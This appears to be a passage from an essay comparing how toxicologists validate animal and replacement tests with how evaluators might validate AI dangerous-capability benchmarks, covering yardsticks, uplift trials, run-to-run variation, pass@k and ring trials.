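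AI evaluators would probably face the opposite imbalance. Suppose that 2 of 100 models could help someone carry out a serious attack. An evaluation that cleared all 100 would be 98 percent accurate, but its sensitivity would be zero because it would miss both dangerous models. Evaluators therefore need to report sensitivity and specificity separately. A missed danger and a false alarm also have very different consequences, which matters when setting the cut-off.

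### How good is the animal test?

The rat acute oral test estimates the dose of a chemical that kills half the animals, and regulators use that dose to choose the warning on the chemical's label. *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) collected 7,574 results for 2,441 chemicals, at least two for each. On average, a repeat study put a chemical in the same hazard category about 60 percent of the time. Across the United Nations system's five categories for acute oral toxicity, the figure ranged from 49 percent for the second most toxic to 75 percent for the least toxic.

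A few of the disagreements were enormous. One study of iridium tetrachloride put the lethal dose at 4.67 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and another put it at 1,560. Most disagreements were much smaller, and the researchers suggest a margin of uncertainty of about a factor of 1.7 in either direction. That is still enough to move many chemicals into a different category. The chemicals' structure, physical properties and uses did not explain which ones gave inconsistent results.

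The true reproducibility may be somewhat higher than 60 percent. The databases often didn't show whether two identical values came from two studies or from one study entered twice, so Karmaus and colleagues generally kept only one. This avoided double counting, but it probably also removed some matching results from separate studies. Karmaus and colleagues also lacked details such as the strain of rat, so some of the variation may come from differences in how laboratories ran the test.

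The mouse test for skin sensitisation is more consistent. *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023), a National Academies report for the US EPA, cites an analysis of 296 chemicals in which repeat tests gave the same classification 86 percent of the time. Results are less consistent when the test must also distinguish strong sensitisers from weaker ones. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (2026), a review by Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, includes a three-category analysis in which repeat tests confirmed 69 percent of strong sensitisers, 68 percent of other sensitisers and 52 percent of non-sensitisers.

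Another analysis in the same review put the figure for non-sensitisers at 80 percent. The analysis with the lower figure included every chemical with at least two studies and gave each study equal weight. The one with the higher figure required at least three studies and took the majority result as the right answer. Both methods are reasonable, so a reproducibility figure means little without the method used to calculate it. The National Academies committee adds that analyses like these used whatever studies were in a database, without a systematic search or a check for bias, and warns against applying the results to animal tests in general.

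The mouse test's specificity of 22 percent shows that a consistent test can still disagree with results in humans. Natsch and colleagues also used a larger set of 96 chemicals, which experts had classified from patch tests, clinical reports and histories of safe use. On this set, the mouse test had a sensitivity of 99 percent and a specificity of 39 percent. The larger set has 28 non-sensitisers instead of 9, but its compilers documented their judgements less thoroughly. Results from both sets suggest that the mouse test rarely misses a human sensitiser but often raises a false alarm.

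Scientists cannot deliberately test lethal doses on people, so there are no equivalent human results to compare with the rat test. The National Academies give figures for other kinds of harm, mostly from drugs. In a study of 150 drugs, tests in one or more animal species had detected 70 percent of the toxic effects that later appeared in people. In another, of 142 drugs approved in Japan, overall agreement between animal and human results was 48 percent. The National Academies committee concluded that animal tests are generally good at revealing obvious harm such as malformations and at showing whether a substance causes cancer, but have been less successful at detecting harm to the developing brain. It advised the EPA not to make animal tests the only standard for accepting new methods.

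### What an unreliable yardstick does to the score

A simple calculation shows how errors in the reference affect a new test's score. Suppose that the test and the reference each give the right answer 90 percent of the time, that there are only two possible answers, and that their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Suppose a test and the reference it is checked against each give the right yes-or-no answer 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree only 82 percent of the time, so the test will appear less accurate than it is. Even a perfect test would score only 90 percent, because it would appear wrong whenever the reference was wrong. More generally, if the test is right with probability p and the reference with probability q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

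The assumption of independent errors matters a great deal because a test that made exactly the same mistakes as the reference would agree with it every time.

| True accuracy of the new test | Its errors | Agreement with a reference that is 90 percent accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 90% |
| 90% | Independent of the reference's errors | 82% |
| 90% | The same as the reference's errors | 100% |

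A developer who picked the test with the highest agreement would choose the last one and reject the perfect test.

The same reasoning gives a rough correction for KeratinoSens, which matched the mouse test for 77 percent of chemicals. If repeats of the mouse test agree 86 percent of the time and its errors are random, each run is right about 92 percent of the time. A perfect test would then match it for only 92 percent of chemicals, and KeratinoSens's true accuracy would be about 82 percent. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different sets of chemicals. The correction also covers only random errors. If the mouse test gets a chemical wrong every time, repeating it won't reveal the mistake.

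Such a mistake may have happened with fat-soluble chemicals. Several cell-based and chemical tests seemed to miss many fat-soluble sensitisers, and the OECD listed this as a limitation of one of them, the h-CLAT. Natsch and colleagues suspected that the mouse test was wrong instead. Of the 11 fat-soluble chemicals that were positive in mice and had human patch-test data, 5 were non-sensitisers in people, compared with 2 of 40 less fat-soluble chemicals. In the larger human data set, the proportions were 38 and 13 percent.

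Their explanation is that high doses of fat-soluble chemicals irritate the skin, and the irritation makes immune cells multiply without an allergy. This is plausible but unproven, and the numbers are small. Natsch works for Givaudan, which developed KeratinoSens and benefits if the mouse test is at fault, although the other two authors work for US and European government bodies. Even if their explanation is wrong, the disagreement between the tests could not show which one was wrong, and only the human data could help with that.

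Toxicologists have since begun to compare new methods with both animal and human data. *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation* (Casati, Asturiol and colleagues, 2022) describes three methods that the OECD accepted in 2021 as replacements for the animal tests. The simplest combines KeratinoSens with two other tests and takes the majority result. The three methods had balanced accuracies of 80 to 84 percent against the mouse test and 69 to 88 percent against human data. The mouse test's balanced accuracy against the same human data was 58 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, since it counted only their high-confidence results, and the human data included few non-sensitisers. Still, toxicologists could not have found that a replacement was better than the mouse test by measuring only how well the two agreed.

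Toxicologists disagree about how much an animal test's inconsistency should matter when they judge newer tests. In a 2026 review, Karmaus and colleagues argue that nobody should expect a new test to be more precise than a repeat of the animal test. The National Academies committee accepts such comparisons for direct replacements, as in skin sensitisation, but generally wants the EPA to judge new tests mainly on their own reproducibility, range of application and value for protecting health. Kopańska and Hartung (2026), in *Next generation validation for next generation risk assessment*, go further and would put much more weight on whether a test reflects the biological mechanism of harm.

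### Looking for a yardstick for dangerous AI

To fill in the same four cells for cyber-attack capability, an evaluator would need to know which models could enable a serious attack. The lack of an attack doesn't show that a model is harmless, because its safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried to misuse it. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm. If a high score leads a developer to add safeguards and nothing bad happens, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the safeguards were necessary.

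The small number of models also limits what such a check can show. Even if evaluators knew that ten models were dangerous and their evaluation had flagged all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That figure assumes the ten models are independent examples, and models from the same developer often aren't, so the uncertainty could be greater.

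**Randomised trials** avoid some of these difficulties, because the researchers create the outcome they measure. They randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, give both groups the same task and compare how many succeed. The difference is called uplift. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group succeeds more often just because its members were more skilled to begin with.

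*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. In the language model group, 5.2 percent completed the whole process, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The language model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent. A pooled estimate suggested that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

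The models in the trial performed strongly on biology benchmarks, so the trial's result is evidence against treating a high benchmark score as proof that a novice will succeed in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because only nine people in the whole trial completed the process. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 640 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence of how much today's models would help the same people.

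To validate an evaluation with a trial, researchers would have to run the trial with several models whose scores differ and see whether the higher-scoring models provide more uplift. Criterion validity requires scores and outcomes to vary together, so a trial of one model isn't enough, however large it is. For cyber-attack capability, researchers could ask novices to break into a simulated company network with each model's help. This would only approximate a real attack, because there would be no real defenders or victims, and it would not test attacks that a model carries out alone.

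**Real work** provides an outcome that no test author designed. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports such outcomes from OpenAI's own research. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models.

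These tasks have an advantage over almost any benchmark because somebody needed them done. If a benchmark had implied that the agents could complete 80 percent of tasks of this length, the 46 percent figure would be a reason to doubt it. The gap between 79 and 25 percent also suggests that a single score for "AI research" would be a poor guide to performance on any particular part of the job.

But OpenAI's staff decided which tasks to give the agents, and that choice affects the average. If half the tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, the success rates above give an average of 52 percent. If staff learn that the agents are good at monitoring and raise monitoring's share to three quarters, the average rises to about 66 percent without any improvement in the agents. This could explain some of the increase since March, although a doubling would take a large change in the mix of tasks.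 OpenAI also made the estimates itself, about its own products.

Research tasks aren't attacks either, so these figures can't validate a cyber evaluation directly. Penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, would be a closer match. It is legal and produces a fairly clear result. If models do some of this work, evaluators could compare each model's benchmark score with the number of serious weaknesses it finds. They would have to account for some companies' systems being much easier to break into than others.

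Human experts can do the same tasks as the models, which shows how hard the tasks are and makes a model's score easier to interpret. It doesn't provide an outside outcome, because the experts' scores come from the same test. For hacking puzzles, a more informative check is whether professional attackers outscore people who know a lot about computers but have never broken into one. If they don't, the puzzles probably measure something other than skill at attacking. Even if they do, the result would apply to AI models only in part, since a model can be excellent at tasks that people find hard and poor at ones they find easy.

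Experts can also judge what a model could do. Natsch and colleagues used similar judgements in their larger human data set, for which experts classified chemicals by weighing several kinds of evidence. These classifications matched those from the stricter review for 53 of the 55 chemicals that appeared in both sets, which gives toxicologists some reason to trust such judgements. AI evaluators would first need a similar set of cases with better evidence to find out how often their experts are right.

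**Incidents** show what a model has done outside tests. One well-documented case can reveal a false negative, if a model carries out a kind of attack that an evaluator had concluded it could not. Incidents are much less useful for judging specificity, because nobody knows how many people tried to misuse a model and failed, victims may keep quiet, and investigators can't always tell which model an attacker used or how much it contributed. Doctors' reports of allergic patients have the same limitation. They can show that a chemical causes allergies in some people, but a lack of reports doesn't show that it doesn't cause them unless many people have used it and somebody would have noticed.

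### When two tests agree only with each other

Comparing a new benchmark with an old one is easier than getting outside evidence, but agreement between them may show little, even though it counts towards convergent validity. In toxicology, *The LLNA*, a review of the mouse test, reports that the test agreed with standard guinea pig tests for 89 percent of chemicals. The mouse test and the guinea pig tests each agreed with human data for only 72 percent.

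Suppose, as a simplification, that all three figures applied to the same 100 chemicals. Each animal test would be wrong on 28 of them. If their errors were independent, both tests would be wrong on roughly 8 chemicals, and they would agree on 60. For them to agree on 89, both must be wrong on about 22. The tests would share most of their mistakes, and a toxicologist who used one to check the other would miss them.

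AI benchmarks can share errors in many ways. Two sets of hacking puzzles may both reward a model for knowing where puzzle authors hide flags, or the answers to both may have been in its training data. More generally, benchmark results can agree because newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measures how strongly scores on different benchmarks correlate, using July 2026 data from a public leaderboard. Of the twelve benchmarks covered, four were "economic" ones meant to resemble paid professional work, and the other eight tested things like academic knowledge and scientific coding. Complete scores were available for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.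 Release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores.

Zhu tested in two ways whether the four economic benchmarks measure anything distinct. One was a structural test of whether they form a separate factor after accounting for release date. They did not, since the data supported only one factor for all twelve benchmarks under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

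In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks, using either a simple average or three factors. The average explained 77 percent of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81 percent. The improvement was small but statistically reliable, which suggests that the benchmarks measure more than one general ability.

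These results are compatible because the structural test is stricter. A second factor passes only if it is larger than one would expect in random data, which is difficult with 96 configurations. A pattern much too weak to pass that test can still improve predictions. But three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information wasn't specifically economic. And when Zhu used decision-tree methods, which fitted the data less well, the simple average predicted better than the three factors.

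Zhu recommends that benchmark developers run both tests and say which one a claim of validity depends on. This would be an improvement, but "predictive" here means only that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on another. As Zhu acknowledges, both tests use only leaderboard scores, so they do not show whether those scores predict how well a model does professional work. If all twelve benchmarks shared a flaw, such as rewarding models that had practised on similar questions, both tests could still give encouraging results.

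Agreement with an outside outcome is stronger evidence because the outcome is less likely to share the benchmark's flaws. Memorising old puzzles can raise a model's benchmark score, but it doesn't make a company's network easier to break into. An outside outcome can still mislead if newer models do better on everything. A 2026 model would probably have higher cyber scores than a 2024 model and also give novices more help, but a poetry benchmark might have predicted that extra help too.

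Zhu suggests comparing models from the same release period, to hold the general trend fixed. Evaluators could go further by finding models of similar age and general ability but different cyber scores, and running a trial with each. If the model with the higher cyber score provided more uplift, general progress would be a less likely explanation. Such models may be hard to find, and each comparison would require two trials.

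## How much do results vary when one evaluator repeats the test?

Validation bodies expect a laboratory that repeats a skin sensitisation test to reach the same verdict for at least 80 to 85 percent of chemicals. AI agents can be much less consistent than that on individual tasks, and their overall scores often vary by several percentage points between runs. Variation in a toxicity test is mostly error, but an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts has shown that it can do the task, which matters if an attacker can keep trying.

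### Counting verdicts that stay the same

For tests that give a yes-or-no result, toxicologists usually measure within-laboratory reproducibility by testing a set of coded chemicals in three independent runs. Reproducibility is the share of chemicals classified the same way in all three.

To show how much results vary, the repeated runs have to be separate experiments. Givaudan first offered data on 28 chemicals that it had tested in KeratinoSens only once each, with three measurements in the same experiment. ECVAM's reviewers relied instead on a later set of 14 chemicals, 12 of which were classified the same way all three times. That set was not fully blind, because Givaudan chose six of the chemicals and hid their identity only from the person running the test. ECVAM had supplied the other eight under code.

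Twelve out of 14 is 85.7 percent, just above the 85 percent target, which the reviewers took from the standards for skin irritation tests. One more disagreement would have lowered the figure to 79 percent. With so few chemicals, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 98 percent, so the study couldn't establish whether KeratinoSens's true rate was above the target.

Three other skin sensitisation tests show how much the figure can vary:

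- The direct peptide reactivity assay (DPRA) measures how much of two short protein fragments a chemical uses up. EURL ECVAM (2013), as ECVAM is now called, reports reproducibility of 87 percent overall. The lead laboratory managed only 73 percent, while one of the laboratories new to the test reached 100.
- The electrophilic allergen screening assay (EASA) replaces the protein fragments with two simpler chemical probes. Reinke, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the Electrophilic Allergen Screening Assay*, report 94 percent in one laboratory and 100 percent in three others, for 12 coded chemicals.
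- Epi2SensA measures the activity of four genes in laboratory-grown human skin. Pellevoisin, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the Epi2SensA Method Using the EpiDerm™ Model*, first found an average of 63.9 percent across three laboratories, and later 83.3 percent.

The Epi2SensA laboratories did no new tests between those two figures. The required minimum was 80 percent, and the study's managers changed two rules after seeing the results. They accepted concentrations at which 60 percent of the tissue survived, instead of 80 percent, and they required at least two genes to respond, instead of one, before calling a chemical a sensitiser. Both changes may be sensible, since a single gene can cross its cut-off by chance. But because the managers had already seen the results when they chose the new rules, 83.3 percent is probably too optimistic for a new set of chemicals.

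The targets are partly a matter of convention. The scientific committee that reviewed the DPRA said its 85 percent target reflected what a laboratory test can realistically achieve, what earlier studies had accepted, the plan to combine the DPRA with other tests, and the study's statistical power. The targets still have consequences, because a similar new method must reach them before the OECD will add it to the guideline that covers the DPRA.

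### Borderline chemicals and repeated mistakes

A target of 85 percent is stricter than it looks. Suppose that each run gives the right class with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Three runs agree if all are right or all are wrong:

0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73

If a test classifies chemicals correctly 90 percent of the time, three runs give the same result for only 73 percent of chemicals. To raise that share to 85 percent, each run would have to be correct about 95 percent of the time. For a borderline chemical, which each run classifies correctly with probability 0.6, all three results match only 28 percent of the time.

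The result therefore depends heavily on which chemicals are in the set. If a run classifies clear cases correctly 99 percent of the time and borderline ones 60 percent of the time, a set of 12 chemicals with two borderline ones has an expected reproducibility of 86 percent. With four borderline chemicals, the expected reproducibility of the same test is 74 percent. Jacobs, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology*, make the same point about past validation studies, whose chances of success depended on how many chemicals lay close to the cut-off.

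Some toxicologists would rather compare the underlying readings, such as the concentration at which an effect begins, because a yes-or-no verdict discards much of the information. AI evaluators could do something similar with AISI's simulated attack on a company network. If they recorded how many of the 32 steps a model completed in each run, they could see differences between runs that would otherwise all be marked "failed".

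Toxicologists can also build repetition into the test. In the EASA, a laboratory tests a chemical twice with each probe and adds a third repetition if the first two disagree, so each verdict is in effect a majority of three. KeratinoSens has a similar rule. If single runs are right 90 percent of the time, majority verdicts are right 97 percent of the time, and three majority verdicts all agree 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for three single runs. For borderline chemicals, agreement rises only from 28 to 32 percent.

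As with the mouse test, consistent results can still be wrong. All four EASA laboratories, including the three with perfect reproducibility, classified ethyl acrylate as a non-sensitiser, although it is a weak sensitiser in mice.

### Luck on the day and luck in the choice of tasks

An AI evaluation's score is uncertain because the agent might do better or worse if it tried the same tasks again, or if it tried different tasks of the same kind. Within-laboratory reproducibility concerns only the variation from repeating the same tasks.

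Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks in a single run. The standard error, which is roughly how far such a score typically falls from the agent's true average, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

That is five percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 60 percent. The five points include both kinds of uncertainty, and the score alone doesn't show how much comes from each. Three hypothetical agents with the same average show this.

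| Agent's chance of solving each task | Error from run-to-run variation | Error from choice of tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 0 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| 90% on half the tasks, 10% on the rest | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points |
| 50% on every task | 5 points | 0 points | 5 points |

(The errors combine as squares, so 3 and 4 make 5.)

Repeating the evaluation reduces only the error from run-to-run variation. If the second agent tries all 100 tasks ten times, that error falls from three points to about one, but the total error falls only to about four. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) conclude that an evaluator with a fixed budget of attempts should spread them over as many tasks as possible. In their example, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68 percent lower than 10 tasks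 with 40 attempts each. Once an evaluator has used every available task, only more attempts can reduce the error further. Cyber evaluators may run out of tasks early, because realistic ones take a lot of work to build.

GPT-5.5 beat Claude Mythos Preview by 2.8 points on AISI's expert-level tasks. At scores around 70 percent, a single run of even AISI's full 95-task suite would have a standard error of nearly five points. Some of the uncertainty cancels out because both models attempted the same tasks, but a lead this small is still weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at hacking.

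### Ten runs of the same agents

The most detailed evidence on run-to-run variation comes from coding. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested six agents, made by combining three models with two scaffolds, on the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. In each task, an agent has to fix a real reported software problem, and automated tests check the result. Each agent ran through the full set ten times at each of two settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

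The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the model Qwen3-32B in one scaffold scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent under identical conditions. A developer who ran the test once before and once after changing the agent could easily see a three-point improvement due only to chance.

The two settings differed in temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each token. At temperature zero the model should always take the most likely token, so every run should be the same. The runs still differed, because small rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic depend on the hardware and on how the computer groups requests. Qwen3-32B's scores in the same scaffold ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent at temperature zero. The variation at this setting was no smaller for any of the six agents and was larger for four.

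Testing at temperature zero can also understate a model's capability. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, averaged 31.4 percent in one scaffold at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero. Choosing zero for repeatability would have lowered the score by about a third without making the results more repeatable.

Tiny differences can have large effects because everything an agent writes influences what it does next. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow as tasks get longer, though they didn't test this. If it does, results from evaluations built on long simulated attacks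 would be less repeatable.

They also worked out how many runs an evaluator needs. For a typical standard deviation between runs of σ = 1.5 points, and a real difference between two agents of Δ points, the number of runs per agent is about:

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a difference of five points takes two runs, two points takes nine, and one point takes 36. These counts account only for variation between runs. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4 percent in the other scaffold, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points. The standard error of a single run at that level is about 2.1 points, which implies that the choice of the 500 tasks adds roughly another 1.5 points that more runs would not reduce.

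The study covers coding, not hacking, and its models were already well behind the leading ones when it was published. Its figures are therefore better treated as a reason to measure variation in cyber evaluations than as an estimate of its size.

### A consistency score and its trap

Mustahsan and colleagues propose that evaluators report a second number next to the pass rate, the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which psychologists and medical researchers use to judge the reliability of measurements:

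ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which is large if some tasks are much harder for the agent than others. The variance within tasks, σ_w², is large if the agent often gets different results when it repeats the same task. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than from luck. Researchers usually call values above 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor.

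Most of the agents in the study tried each question 64 times. On GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search had ICCs between 0.304 and 0.774, depending on the level. On a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, eight models had ICCs from 0.496 to 0.735. The ICC estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 attempts per question on GAIA's easier levels and about 32 on the hardest, so an ICC based on two or three runs is unreliable.

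Repeating a test can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. On 50 FRAMES questions, GPT-4o with search answered 63.5 percent correctly, and the 95 percent confidence interval still ran from 52 to 75 percent after 64 attempts at each question.

An agent can be very consistent and still have a low ICC. If it solved every task 99 percent of the time, its ICC would be zero because no task would be harder than any other. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low ICC can mean that the tasks differ too little in difficulty. Even so, they read the results on GAIA's hardest level as showing that GPT-5, with an ICC of 0.629, was much more consistent than GPT-4o, with 0.304.

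The toxicologists' measure leads to the opposite conclusion. If p is the chance of success on a task, the chance that three attempts agree is 1 − 3p(1 − p), which averages 1 − 3σ_w² over all tasks. The study's figures imply a σ_w² of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. Three attempts would therefore agree on about 87 percent of questions for GPT-4o, which meets the target of 85 percent, and on about 72 percent for GPT-5, which does not.

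GPT-4o was consistent mainly because it was nearly always wrong. Only 6.6 percent of its answers were correct, compared with 44.2 percent for GPT-5. A toxicity test that classified every chemical as harmless would also be perfectly reproducible. Toxicologists guard against this by including known sensitisers and non-sensitisers among the test chemicals. An AI evaluation could similarly include tasks that the model can certainly do and tasks that it certainly can't, although the agreement figure would then depend on how many of each the evaluator included.

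### When one success is enough

Whether a chemical causes allergies doesn't change between runs of a test, so if two runs disagree, at least one is wrong. The cause is usually something in the laboratory. Reinke and colleagues traced some failed EASA runs to a broken air-conditioning system and others to new batches of plastic plates. Laboratories discard such runs under rules set in advance, and taking the majority result corrects most of the remaining errors.

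Some variation in AI results is also this kind of error, for example when a server responds slowly or a tool crashes. Mustahsan and colleagues counted these runs as wrong answers, including any that took longer than 120 seconds. That is reasonable for judging how useful an agent is to a customer, but it can understate what the model can do.

The rest of the variation comes from the agent. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a simulated network on each attempt. If an evaluator ran three attempts and reported the majority result, there would be a 97 percent chance of the report being "cannot do it". An attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting in at least once, and one who tried 44 times would have a 99 percent chance.

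AI researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. The average success rate alone doesn't determine either. For example, two models could each solve 10 percent of 100 tasks on average. Model A always solves the same ten tasks and never the others, while Model B has a 10 percent chance of solving each task.

| | Model A | Model B |
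|---|---|---|
| Average success in one attempt | 10% | 10% |
| At least one success in 5 attempts | 10% | 41% |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 10% | 65% |
| Success in all 5 attempts | 10% | 0.001% |

An evaluation that reported only the average would not distinguish the two models, though a company that needs dependable work on those ten tasks would find Model A more useful, and a patient attacker could do more harm with Model B.

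Real agents fall somewhere in between. In one of the scaffolds tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88 percent at least once in five attempts, so it must have had almost no chance of solving many of them. Devstral-2 had the largest gain from one attempt to five, at 24.9 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview had a 37-point gap between the optimistic bound (tasks solved at least once) and the pessimistic bound (tasks solved every time), although the paper's summary gives 24.9 points as the largest such gap.

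The number of attempts an evaluator should allow depends on the attack. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can retry as often as their budget allows, and can usually tell when an exploit has worked. An attacker on a live network may be caught. If each failed attempt has a 20 percent chance of being detected and ending the attack, the 65 percent chance of success within ten attempts falls to about 34 percent. A high pass@k is therefore more worrying for finding vulnerabilities than for breaking into a well-defended company.

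Scoring errors also matter more when a single success is enough to show a capability. If a grader wrongly passes 1 percent of failed attempts, an agent with no ability has about a 10 percent chance of being scored as successful at least once in ten attempts, and about a 63 percent chance in a hundred. An evaluator should read the record of a rare success before treating it as evidence of a capability.

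Ruling out a capability takes more attempts than finding one. An evaluator needs 29 attempts at the same task to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success from an agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time. Few evaluators will be able to run that many attempts at a long simulated attack, where one attempt can use up a very large computing budget.

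## Would a second evaluator reach the same result?

Nobody has yet published a good answer for cyber capability evaluations. Toxicologists use ring trials to answer this question, and these have stopped or delayed several tests that seemed to work well in the laboratory that developed them. Government AI institutes have run three joint exercises since 2024. These exposed faults in the institutes' set-ups but did not show how often the institutes would agree about a model's ability to hack. A study of agent leaderboards suggests that agreement depends heavily on whether the second evaluator uses the same scaffold as the first.

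### How a ring trial works

Toxicologists usually measure between-laboratory reproducibility as the share of test chemicals that all participating laboratories classify the same way. Before doing so, they check that other laboratories can run the test.

This first stage is called transfer. The laboratory that developed the test gives its written protocol to other laboratories, ideally including some that have never used the method. Their staff receive training, try the test and report unclear instructions while the developer can still correct them. Transfer shows whether the protocol leaves out anything a competent newcomer needs, such as habits that nobody wrote down.

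A trial manager then sends every laboratory the same chemicals under code numbers. The technicians don't know what they are testing, so they can't repeat a run just because a well-known sensitiser came out negative. Nobody may adjust the protocol any more during this stage, which Jacobs and colleagues compare to a long bicycle race with no service technician.

Finally, the manager checks whether the laboratories' verdicts agree often enough to meet a target, typically 80 percent for skin tests. The five laboratories in the KeratinoSens trial exceeded that target.

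If agreement requires a unanimous verdict, the agreement rate falls as more laboratories take part. Suppose each laboratory classifies a chemical correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Two laboratories will agree on 90.5 percent of chemicals, three on about 86 percent and five on about 77 percent. The same test would meet an 80 percent target with three laboratories and miss it with five.

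Trials that compare readings instead of verdicts can also be smaller. Trials of skin and eye tests have needed up to 24 chemicals per laboratory. A trial of a test on fish gill cells used six chemicals in five laboratories and compared the concentrations at which half the cells died. The results would also remain useful if regulators later moved the cut-off between "positive" and "negative", since nobody would have to repeat the experiments.

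### What goes wrong in a second laboratory

Jacobs and colleagues list eleven tests that had problems during validation. One of the worst results came from the MCF-7 proliferation assay, which uses breast cancer cells that multiply in response to oestrogen. For substances that block the hormone, the laboratories agreed on only 14 of 26 items (54 percent), while tossing coins would have produced agreement on about half. Validation of the test stopped after 2012.

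Good repeatability within one laboratory did not guarantee that a test would work in others. An early version of another oestrogen test, ER CALUX, gave encouraging results when its own laboratory repeated it, but other laboratories could not get it to work. Its developers had to build a new cell line, which did work in other laboratories and became part of an OECD guideline.

Some of the causes were very hard to foresee. A test on mouse embryonic stem cells needs small clumps of cells to float freely in a dish. Laboratories bought dishes from the specified supplier under the specified order number, but the cells stuck to them. The dishes for the American market had probably been sterilised differently from the German ones. In a trial of a skin irritation test, shipments of living tissue across the Atlantic arrived a day late, and laboratories used it because nobody had told them not to. The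 delays coincided with failed runs and inconsistent results.

In a trial of a test for cell poisoning, an experienced laboratory's results for a standard poison differed from those of both the lead laboratory and a newcomer. The experienced staff had changed the protocol by treating their plates to help the cells grow, which also made the cells less sensitive to the poison. The organisers would probably not have noticed this if they had used only that laboratory.

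At least four of the eleven tests later succeeded with a new cell line or a revised protocol. A test that fails a ring trial can therefore be repaired, although the repairs take time. The h-CLAT, a skin sensitisation test, needed several trials before laboratories agreed often enough on its results.

### Could toxicologists do without them?

One proposal for the OECD's revised validation guidance would make ring trials optional. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the idea to stakeholders frustrated by how long new tests take to become official guidelines, citing two reports in the trade publication Chemical Watch. The frustration is understandable, because toxicologists are trying to replace many animal tests, and every year of delay means another year of using them.

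Jacobs and colleagues reply that the trials rarely cause the delay. The KeratinoSens trial took less than a year, from mid-2009 to early 2010, but the OECD adopted the test only in 2015. Laboratory work on the fish gill test finished in 2016, and the OECD adopted that test in 2021. They think better preparation would save more time than skipping the trial, because many tests enter validation before they are ready.

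Their other argument is legal. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data, member countries must accept a safety study done in another member country if it followed an OECD guideline and good laboratory practice. A regulator in Japan may have to rely on a result from a Spanish laboratory it knows nothing about. If laboratories often disagreed, companies and regulators could challenge each other's results, and some countries might go back to demanding their own tests, including animal tests.

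This argument is strong for tests that many laboratories will use. It is weaker for a test that only one specialised laboratory will ever run, since no other laboratory needs to reproduce its results. Even then, the laboratory's own results may drift if the test depends on unwritten habits, because staff leave and suppliers change their products.

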